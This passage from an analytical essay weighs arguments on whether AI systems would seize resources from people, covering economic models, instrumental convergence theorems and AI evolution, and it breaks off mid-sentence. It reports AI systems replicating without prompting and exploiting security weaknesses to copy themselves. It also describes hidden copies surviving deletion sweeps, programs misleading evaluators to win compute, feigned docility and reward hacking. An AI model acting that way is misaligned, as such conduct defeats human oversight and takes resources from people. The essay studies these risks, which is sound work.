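If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine has, the price of faulty machines drops. The firm then earns little from copies of them, so it gives them less electricity, and they make fewer copies and die out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and multiply faster. Eventually machines make only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

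The surprising case is the one in between. Buyers get a noisy reading of how many copies a machine has made. One might expect an accurate enough reading to prevent the takeover, but Ely and Szentes prove that it doesn't, however accurate it is. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose readings can be off by up to 10% in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones and the largest vanishingly rare, and that buyers scrap all copies from any machine whose reading is higher than a normal machine could produce. If the chance of an error falls in a straight line to zero at 10%, then:

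- A machine that makes 5% too many copies exceeds the limit 12.5% of the time. Its line shrinks by about 8% per generation, because $1.05 \times 0.875 \approx 0.919$.
- A machine that makes 1% too many exceeds it only 0.5% of the time. Its line grows by about 0.5% per generation, because $1.01 \times 0.995 \approx 1.005$.

Large deviations get caught, but small enough ones get through because the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage in copying as the deviation gets smaller. Once the slightly faulty machines have taken over, the process can repeat from there. Hadfield and Koh call the result a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

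The proof is sound, but several things limit how much it implies about real AI systems. One is how long the effect takes. At 0.5% per generation, the faulty machines take about 140 generations to double their share. If readings were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 generations. That would be thousands of years for a model that its developer replaces every few months, but less than two years for a program that copied itself every hour.

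The result also depends on the largest errors being extremely rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, the machine with 1% too many copies would exceed the limit 5% of the time, and its line would die out. The buyers in the model judge a machine by a single reading, though they could find the 1% excess quite easily by averaging the readings of its ancestors. Real developers can also retrain or withdraw a faulty system, which the model rules out.

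Even so, Ely and Szentes identify a weakness in relying on ownership alone. A company that owns a million AI agents benefits from them only if it can tell what they are doing with their electricity.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from the economy to the state and culture. It argues that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, votes and consumer choices would carry less weight, and institutions would have less reason to look after people.

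Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Korinek's example shows both, depending on how much land people own. If they own half, they are much better off than they were without machines, though the machines absorb three-quarters of the output. If they own 1%, they are worse off than they were without machines.

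*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies most directly to the economic part. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, competition from newly built machines would push those wages down to subsistence. And if AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The essay also argues that there is no reason competition would force anyone to let AI systems own things, since an investor can let an AI agent trade without supervision and still keep the profits.

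The argument holds up well as economics. Its first two steps match the rows of the table in which people own all the land. But the essay predicts that economic power would concentrate in the small fraction of people who own capital, so it does not conclude that most people would be fine. It argues that these owners would stay in charge because truthful AI advisers would help them see a threat to their position coming, and they would be few enough to coordinate against it. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

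Whether a few thousand people or the machines own the land makes little difference to someone who lives on wages, because either way that person can't pay the electricity bill without a transfer from someone else. So the argument between the essay and Kulveit and colleagues is largely about whether anybody remains in control, and both sides expect most people to lose their economic leverage.

The essay also tries to make the scenario it criticises convincing. In its version, hundreds of companies sell slightly misaligned AI systems, and their customers gradually accept that the systems spend resources on their own projects, even worthless ones. People who object keep their money invested, but they start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. It seems possible that people would give away their share like this, but it would be slow and would require a great many of them to stop caring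 about their own money.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies notice what is happening to them and fight about it. The American local votes against data centres are a small example. But Jedlička also warns that the conflict could itself be very disruptive, and could start before the technology is good enough to justify it.

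How much this protects people depends on whether they keep the power to resist. According to Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, regards liberal democracy as a historical aberration. On this view, it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states, and it may not survive once states no longer need them. That reading of history is contestable. Some states need little labour from their citizens, such as those that live on oil, and still share the proceeds generously with them, though others don't. If Duvenaud is even partly right, people would find it easier to secure a share of the land, the machines or the tax revenue while governments and employers still need their work.

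## Would AI agents seek more resources whatever their goals?

Korinek assumes in the model that machines absorb resources. A real AI agent would need a reason to seek more than it already has. The second step of the argument rests on instrumental convergence, which is supposed to provide that reason.

### Two versions of the claim

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would make fewer of them if someone switched it off, changed its goal or took away its steel. It therefore has a reason to prevent all of these and to get more steel, even if it feels no fear and has no liking for steel.

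In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent agent would not necessarily be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

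Bostrom's claim is more cautious because it is about what many agents would probably do. Neither thesis specifies how much an agent would take, and whether agents conflict can depend on that amount. Suppose Grace's pair, one of whom wants everything red and the other everything cubic, have 100 units of energy between them. If each project needs 30 units, both can finish, but if each needs 80, they are in conflict, although a thing can be both red and cubic. If there is always another planet to paint or carve, no supply will be enough for both.

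### An agent that takes what it doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. In the model, the world consists of separate regions. The agent's actions in a region can use up or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. It scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

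Suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. One might expect it to leave them alone, as it has no interest in what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if:

1. the agent gets back whatever it spends on taking them, as someone who builds solar panels eventually gets back the energy that went into them;
2. its plans for the other regions leave it enough spare resources to get started;
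3. the resources it takes let it achieve a higher score elsewhere than it could without them.

An agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources there if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

A toy universe made of bits illustrates the model. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts with ten 0s. Using only its own bits, it has to burn five to change the other five, and scores 5. If it can also burn ten bits in a neighbouring region, it can change all ten of its own and score 10. It would leave that region alone only if it valued keeping it intact at more than 5. But if the agent had only two 0s left to change, it would need to burn only two of the neighbouring bits.

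The model also bears on a common objection, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that powerful agents would ignore us because space holds so many resources. An agent with enough unfinished work would use both the asteroids and the Earth. Every square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so anyone who expects the agent to leave the land alone has to show that taking it would use more resources than it yields.

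That might be easier to show than Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest. People can defend what they have, and can switch off an agent they catch stealing. The agent then doesn't get back what it spent, so the first condition fails. The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser that knows how every plan will turn out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems have to approximate, and that the model can't predict which strategies such systems would find.

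### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that applies to many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the theorem in detail and then criticises it.

A small case shows the idea. An agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, after which it can choose any one of three others. Nobody knows what it values, so we assign the four outcomes rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random. There are 24 ways to do this. The reward of 4 goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to one of the other three outcomes in 18. So carrying on is the best choice three times in four. With *n* outcomes on that side instead of three, the proportion is

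$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 99% when *n* is 99.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in *s* itself, and $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step's reward relative to the previous step's. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula gives the average reward per step that the agent could get after *s*. If the four rewards in the small case are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Carrying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

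The general theorem compares two choices that lead to separate parts of the world. If the possible futures after the first choice include a copy of those after the second, perhaps with the states relabelled, then the first choice is optimal for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states as the second. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

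The theorem is about options, and applying it to resources such as electricity or land takes a further step. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that people who fear AI takeover run together three claims:

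- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Evidence for the first claim therefore does little to support the last one, which arguments for catastrophe depend on.

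The usual informal argument for the last claim is that developers will build misaligned agents by mistake. This has happened. One agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But misalignment comes in degrees, and an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned. Thorstad argues that no known case comes close to the degree the claim requires, and that many of the known cases involve very simple systems.

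The lack of examples is only weak evidence of safety, because an agent confined to a game with keys and chests couldn't have done anything catastrophic. But Thorstad is right that the bucket and key examples don't establish the last claim either.

Thorstad then makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem addresses the wrong step in the argument. If an agent is already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown explains why people can't easily stop it. But that resistance gives no reason to think an agent would try to take over, since one that wanted only to save whales would also have a reason to stay switched on.

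The second objection supposes that engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the small case, nine such states would be enough to reverse the result, because the best of the twelve outcomes would then be in Dreamland three times in four. If real agents would behave this way, engineers could easily remove the danger. But if they wouldn't, because any sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

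A defender of the theorem can accept that and count only differences that matter to the agent. An agent with goals in the outside world would find many more of these there than in a dream about sheep. This fix is sensible, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values only helping her. If we shuffle those values among the four outcomes, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 arrangements, as in the small case. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad is three-quarters likely to commit a crime. Neither Thorstad's upbringing nor an AI agent's training assigns values at random.

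I think this is the most damaging of the three objections. The theorem would still be mathematically correct, but its relevance would depend on how training shapes goals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### What follows if goals really are random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. One reason is that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but becoming one would take too much time, and the attempt would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

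Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer any plan A to any plan B as the reverse. This is consistent with the three-in-four result. In the small case, each of the four outcomes is best a quarter of the time, so shutdown does as well as any single alternative. Carrying on is better three times in four because it keeps all three alternatives available.

A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, made essentially this point, arguing that to find out whether agents would seek better technology, one should compare their first steps rather than their complete plans. In a simpler version of the commenter's example, an agent has ten steps to turn a dial to a target. It can turn the dial by up to one unit per step, or spend the first step getting a tool and then turn it by up to ten units per step. Without the tool it can reach targets up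 to 10 units away, and with it up to 90. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 90 units, the agent needs the tool in eight cases out of nine.

Gallow replied that it was hard to say what would happen in the commenter's example. More plans begin with getting technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer plans that leave less to chance. The commenter answered that both effects disappear if every result is certain and the number of available actions stays the same. The dial example meets both conditions, and most agents in it still want the tool.

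The remaining dispute is about what agents might care about. The commenter's dial result assumes that an agent cares only about the final position. Gallow allows agents to have desires about everything, including how they get there, so some would prefer small turns for their own sake. The commenter's assumption is more realistic for AI agents because developers mostly train them to get results, although developers also train them to respect limits along the way.

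Gallow accepts that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires, and lead to more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Having more choices later is also different from having more resources, or even from surviving. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if it picks a plan at random and sticks to it, it will probably do so at least once.

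Even a real bias may be small. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either. Gallow concludes that there is some reason to worry about superintelligent machines with random desires, but that catastrophe is not the default outcome.

### When more power is better for everyone

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does plus some others, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, practically any agent that cares about the outcome will choose the larger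 set, whatever its goals. Money, energy and compute come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction, because they make the agent better at almost anything.

Real choices usually involve giving something up, though, and then it may be impossible to say which option confers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes:

- Path A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely.
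- Path B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/6.

An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers path A, which is certain to avoid it, over path B, which carries a 1/6 risk. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers path B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome, compared with 1/3 on path A. Tarsney uses paths like these to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will tend to choose.

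The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that is about as good as possible for every goal. So instrumental convergence predicts most about an agent with a real chance of taking over everything. It predicts rather little about an agent that is one of many in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options.

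Tarsney also points out that one agent's power needn't come at anyone else's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and all of them would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. But two users can't both consume the same kilowatt-hour of electricity, even if each is willing to defer to the other.

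As Tarsney notes, Thorstad and Gallow mainly show that the case for convergence is incomplete, not that AI agents won't seek power. This matters for safety decisions because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

### Goals that need little

An agent's appetite for resources matters more than these theorems suggest, because it affects how much risk the agent will accept to get more. Suppose an agent holds 1 unit of resources and people hold the other 99. It can try to take everything, but if it fails, it loses its 1 unit and achieves nothing. A maximiser will try if its chance of success is greater than the value of 1 unit divided by the value of all 100. The table gives that threshold for four made-up goals, where *r* is the amount of resources.

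| How value depends on resources | Value of 1 unit | Value of 100 units | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally: *r* | 1 | 100 | over 1% |
| Diminishing returns: √*r* | 1 | 10 | over 10% |
| Levels off: *r*/(*r* + 1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | over 50% |
| One unit is enough | 1 | 1 | never worth trying |

So diminishing returns can turn a reckless agent into a fairly careful one. How much it already has also matters. If the agent whose value levels off began with 9 units, it would need a chance of success above 91%.

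But diminishing returns don't remove the motive. If taking the other 99 units had no downside, every agent in the table except the last would do it. Even the last one might, if more resources made it surer of keeping its one unit. An agent that is 99% certain of delivering your milk could still improve its chances a little with a spare van and a second shop. But it could gain at most one percentage point, so a small penalty for taking extra resources would be enough to deter it.

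Many tasks people want done, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug by Friday, need few resources. Grace observes that people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so there may be little economic reason to build agents with very distant goals. But some ordinary business goals have no natural limit. A company can always have more revenue, so an agent told to maximise it would belong in the table's first row.

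One proposal is to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, since building a powerful maximiser to do the job would also count as a good enough plan. Another proposal is to make thrift part of the agent's goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception to the usual pattern, an agent that aims to use as few resources as possible. But developers would first have to get the agent to adopt that goal.

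Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect AI agents to want a lot of resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, describes a superintelligence that cares about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things. If even some of those preferences are open-ended, it would always have a use for more resources. It would also prefer plans that are more likely to work, so it would have a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

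The number of preferences matters here. If each had a 1% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, an agent with a hundred of them would have at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

But an open-ended preference may be too weak to justify much risk or outweigh the agent's other concerns. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on their view that current methods give developers little control over what an AI system ends up wanting.

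### Does it help that AI systems understand morality?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his scenario, the system gives everyone tumours within weeks because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad put a similar case to GPT-4o, a language model that was already far from the best available. It listed sensible strategies when asked how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up the research, it refused and explained that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering.

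Grace also argues that someone who writes down human values from memory might leave out something essential, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. AI systems that learn from many examples of faces hardly ever leave it out. They might learn human values equally well, in which case the literal-minded machine in Russell's story is a poor guide to what to expect.

The argument has some force against the theorems. The theorems treat agents' goals as random because they assume we know nothing about those goals, but we do know something about a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Tarsney says the theorems give no reason to think real AI agents' goals would be anything like random.

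Still, an agent can understand morality without caring about it. A con artist has to know what honesty is in order to seem honest. Thorstad concedes that an agent with bad goals could have a reason to hide them, so a harmful agent might have given the same answer as GPT-4o. Asking one model a few questions isn't enough to distinguish a harmful agent from a harmless one. Agents' behavior when they have something to gain is better evidence, and researchers have begun to measure it.

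A moral concern also has to outweigh what the agent would gain by ignoring it. In the toy universe of bits, the agent spared its neighbour only if it valued doing so at more than the 5 it stood to gain. A mild concern for people might therefore restrain an agent with a small job to finish, but not one that could always use more resources.

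## Would competition among AI systems favour those that take resources from people?

Selection could make AI systems tend to gather resources even if none of them worked out that resources are useful. Systems that happened to gather slightly more compute than others could run more copies of themselves, and eventually most AI systems would descend from them. Ely and Szentes's faulty machines spread in a similar way.

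The argument is about lineages, which are families of AI systems that inherit weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code or design from one another.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave an influential minimal definition of natural selection in 1970. It requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents. These conditions presuppose copying, and AI systems meet each of them to some degree.

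Companies copy a model whenever they deploy it on another server. Some models can also copy themselves. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe one experiment in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt and another in which they exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies.

Variation is harder to produce. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a program that only copies itself doesn't evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point about most computer viruses. AI models differ mainly because developers retrain and redesign them. But *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reproduced itself with variations that its descendants inherited. The model still needed its surroundings to run it, train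 it and sample from it, much as a biological virus needs a host cell. The process may also limit itself, because a lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly stops evolving.

A new AI model often inherits code, data or weights from an older one, but developers also borrow ideas from competitors and start afresh. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI less like Darwin's account of evolution, in which small changes pass from parent to offspring. It could also make AI evolve faster. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a digital counterpart, in which a language model works out what it needs in order to replicate and then finds code that provides it.

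Unequal success is the easiest of Lewontin's conditions to meet. Developers withdraw some models after a few months, while others gain millions of users. By this minimal standard, AI systems already undergo natural selection, but so do most products on a market. Meeting the conditions is therefore not enough to make a system seek power. The conditions also do not specify who or what does the selecting.

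### Why the greedy might win

Hinton has argued in interviews that if several very intelligent systems competed for data centres, the most acquisitive would prevail. More computing would make a system more capable, which would help it get still more computing. A small difference in growth rate could lead to a large difference in size. If two lineages started out equal and one grew by 12% a month while the other grew by 10%, the first would be nearly nine times as large as the second after ten years.

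The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a longer version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich's summary, Hendrycks argues that a competitive economy will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that evolution usually produces selfish creatures. Animals mainly help relatives and others that can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for helping would apply between people and AI systems that surpassed them in every kind of thinking. AI generations are also short, so adaptations that take animals millions of years could appear quickly.

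Both versions hold only if greedier systems end up with more resources. As in Ely and Szentes's model, buyers will pay less for a system they can see is greedy. A greedy system therefore gains more resources only if it can hide its greed, if the people in charge profit from that greed, or if it can get compute without anyone's permission.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started the fullest debate on this question in April 2026 with a paper in the journal PNAS. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

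*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert some that are vital to human survival. This wouldn't require great intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

The rabies example supports the claim about intelligence better than the one about resources. Rabies spreads without taking much from mammals as a whole, and computer viruses have used other people's processors for decades without causing a shortage. To divert vital amounts of electricity, a self-replicating system would have to keep growing while people tried to stop it.

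Müller and colleagues expect attempts to stop it to backfire unless they are perfect. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and the same could happen with AI. Suppose a million copies of a program are running and one of them can hide. Each sweep of the network deletes 99% of the visible copies and misses the hidden one. If the two kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, hidden copies are as common as visible ones after three sweeps, and a hundred times as common after four. But if the copies had no time to multiply between sweeps, only about two would be left after the third, so it also matters how quickly the sweeps follow one another.

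They also worry about the breeder scenario. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, and producing more of either doesn't make an animal harder to control. But AI developers are selecting for intelligence, and people can control animals because people are more intelligent.

### Has AI been domesticated?

The PNAS paper also criticised an earlier argument by Boudry and Friederich that AI is domesticated, in the biologist's sense that people control its reproduction. Many dogs are meek because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. This process satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as well as life in the wild, and it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions by using Lewontin's broad one to show that AI will evolve and then expecting the results of blind selection in the wild.

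Boudry replied to the PNAS paper in a letter to the journal and in a longer essay. One of the paper's examples of AI moving towards an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent, tests the new version and adds successful versions to an archive of possible parents. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests. In a true ecosystem such as Tierra, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, nobody chooses what counts as success. Parasites and parasites of parasites evolved there, although researchers kept Tierra in a closed environment.

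Müller and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that even if a company selects for docile models, others select later on. Platforms may favour models that keep users engaged, and criminals may favour models that get past filters. Boudry answers that all of these are still breeders, just as medieval farmers were without a central breeding plan, and that a cigarette designed to be addictive serves the tobacco company's purposes rather than its own.

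Boudry is probably right that this isn't blind selection, but that doesn't help the people who lose out. If fraudsters keep copying whichever agent steals the most money, they are breeding agents for theft. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system can be dangerous, and mention fighting dogs and military AI. But domestication does offer someone to hold responsible and a point at which the law can step in.

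In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues raised a problem with breeding itself. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for millennia, without knowing about genetics.

The comparison with dogs understates the problem because an AI model, unlike a dog, can be copied exactly. If a model behaves disastrously once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the fault about 90% of the time. If a million copies then do one run a day each, they will behave disastrously about 100 times a day. The fault would then be hard to overlook and the developer could withdraw the model, but that would be too late if even one disaster was unacceptable.

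The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape. Müller and colleagues accept that self-copying in present systems isn't a result of evolution, and that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. The two sides disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become evolvable.

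They also disagree about what would follow an escape. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side wins for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry mentions one exception, the large mammals that people hunted to extinction in the late Pleistocene. Those animals had no allies as intelligent as their hunters, whereas people would have domesticated AI systems to hunt the feral ones. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are reliable and about as capable as their targets.

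### Does selection for usefulness make AI submissive?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Boudry and argues that the pressures on AI produce submissiveness. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, so they evolved a drive to survive and compete, whereas an AI system produces answers for someone else. Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, the system would stop and do nothing to get the power back. People keep the technologies that serve their purposes, which favours systems that please their users over systems that dominate them.

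This explains a fault in chatbots called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever users say. Heylighen considers it dangerous because it can reinforce delusions. But sycophancy also shows that what pleases users isn't always good for them, so selection by users doesn't reliably protect their interests.

An AI system that is useful to one person can also harm another. A landlord might value an agent that finds ways to raise rents, and a trading firm might value one that buys up cheap electricity before anyone else does. Such an agent could be submissive to its owner and still take resources from everyone else. Heylighen's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will compete with people on their own behalf, but hardly any reason to doubt that companies will use AI to compete with people.

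The remark about the power failure describes a model that only answers questions. Researchers can test whether an agent with a long task and access to other computers would just stop.

A system that understood what people were selecting for might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish before it had a reason to pretend, so pretending can't explain how selfishness evolves. They add that for selfishness to evolve, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply is sound about evolution, but misaligned goals could come from a mistake in training, and selection could then preserve them if the systems that had them were good at passing tests.

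### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich observed that GPT-4 wasn't producing GPT-5 by itself. This is less reassuring now, because AI systems do a substantial and growing part of the work of designing new ones. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models what happens if AI systems do all the design work while people still decide how much compute each design gets.

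Evolution in this model is a branching tree in which each program proposes successors that may be very different from it, and earlier designs never recur. A program's fitness is the amount of compute that people give its descendants. Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time, because a program that is good at its job may be bad at designing successors, and then its line declines. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does.

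Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever makes exact copies of itself. Under these assumptions, good designs can no longer get lost, and Harris proves that nearly all the population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable program.

This is good news only if people reward the right thing. Suppose one program deserves a score of 80 and gets it, while another deserves 75 but misleads the evaluators into adding 10. The second scores 85 and so gets more compute. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both, even though people in the model control reproduction completely, as domestication requires.

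Harris suggests rewarding programs for their performance on well-defined computational tasks, because an objective score is harder to influence than a human judge. This would help with ability, but it is less clear what objective test could measure restraint, such as leaving spare compute alone when nobody is watching. High average fitness also doesn't rule out a disaster caused by one rare program. The model is probably too optimistic about human control, because it leaves out communication between AI systems and its programs can't adjust their designs to how people behave.

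### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that depending on people isn't enough for natural selection to make machines kind. Butler had thought this dependence would make them so. Suppose one lineage uses some of its resources to improve public health, and healthier people build more data centres. Every lineage can use the new data centres, including those that did nothing for anyone, so the helpful lineage has used its own resources to help its competitors grow.

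Helping people can benefit AI systems if people favour the helpers in particular, and Lo and Zhao identify a situation in which this matters a great deal. Members of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. OpenAI, for instance, reported running about 10,000 agents simultaneously on a famous problem in fluid mathematics in September 2026, and a fault in the underlying model could have affected all of them. After such a failure, people decide which systems to repair and restart. If they start with the systems that have been helpful, helping improves a lineage's chances of recovering.

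Some made-up numbers show how. A self-serving lineage doubles in a normal generation but shrinks to a tenth of its size after a failure. A helpful one grows only 1.6-fold normally, because helping costs resources, but keeps 0.8 of its size after a failure because people restore it. One generation in five brings a failure. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the right measure is the average logarithm of the growth factor:

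$$0.8\,\ln(\text{normal growth}) + 0.2\,\ln(\text{growth after a failure}).$$

| Lineage | Normal | After a failure | Simple average | Long-run log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Helpful | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| Self-serving, recovers alone | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.51 |

The self-serving lineage has the higher simple average but grows less in the long run. Over five generations with one failure, it grows by a factor of $2^4 \times 0.1 = 1.6$, while the helpful lineage grows by a factor of $1.6^4 \times 0.8 \approx 5.2$. This result doesn't require any system to care about people or plan anything.

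In the third row, the self-serving lineage learns to repair itself. Its growth rises to 0.51, and helping no longer gives an advantage. Even keeping only a third of its size after a failure would be enough to match the growth of the lineage that helps. With these growth factors, the self-serving lineage also wins without repair if failures occur in fewer than about one generation in ten.

Lo and Zhao let a lineage mix the two kinds of behaviour. If people restore only the helpful members and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is

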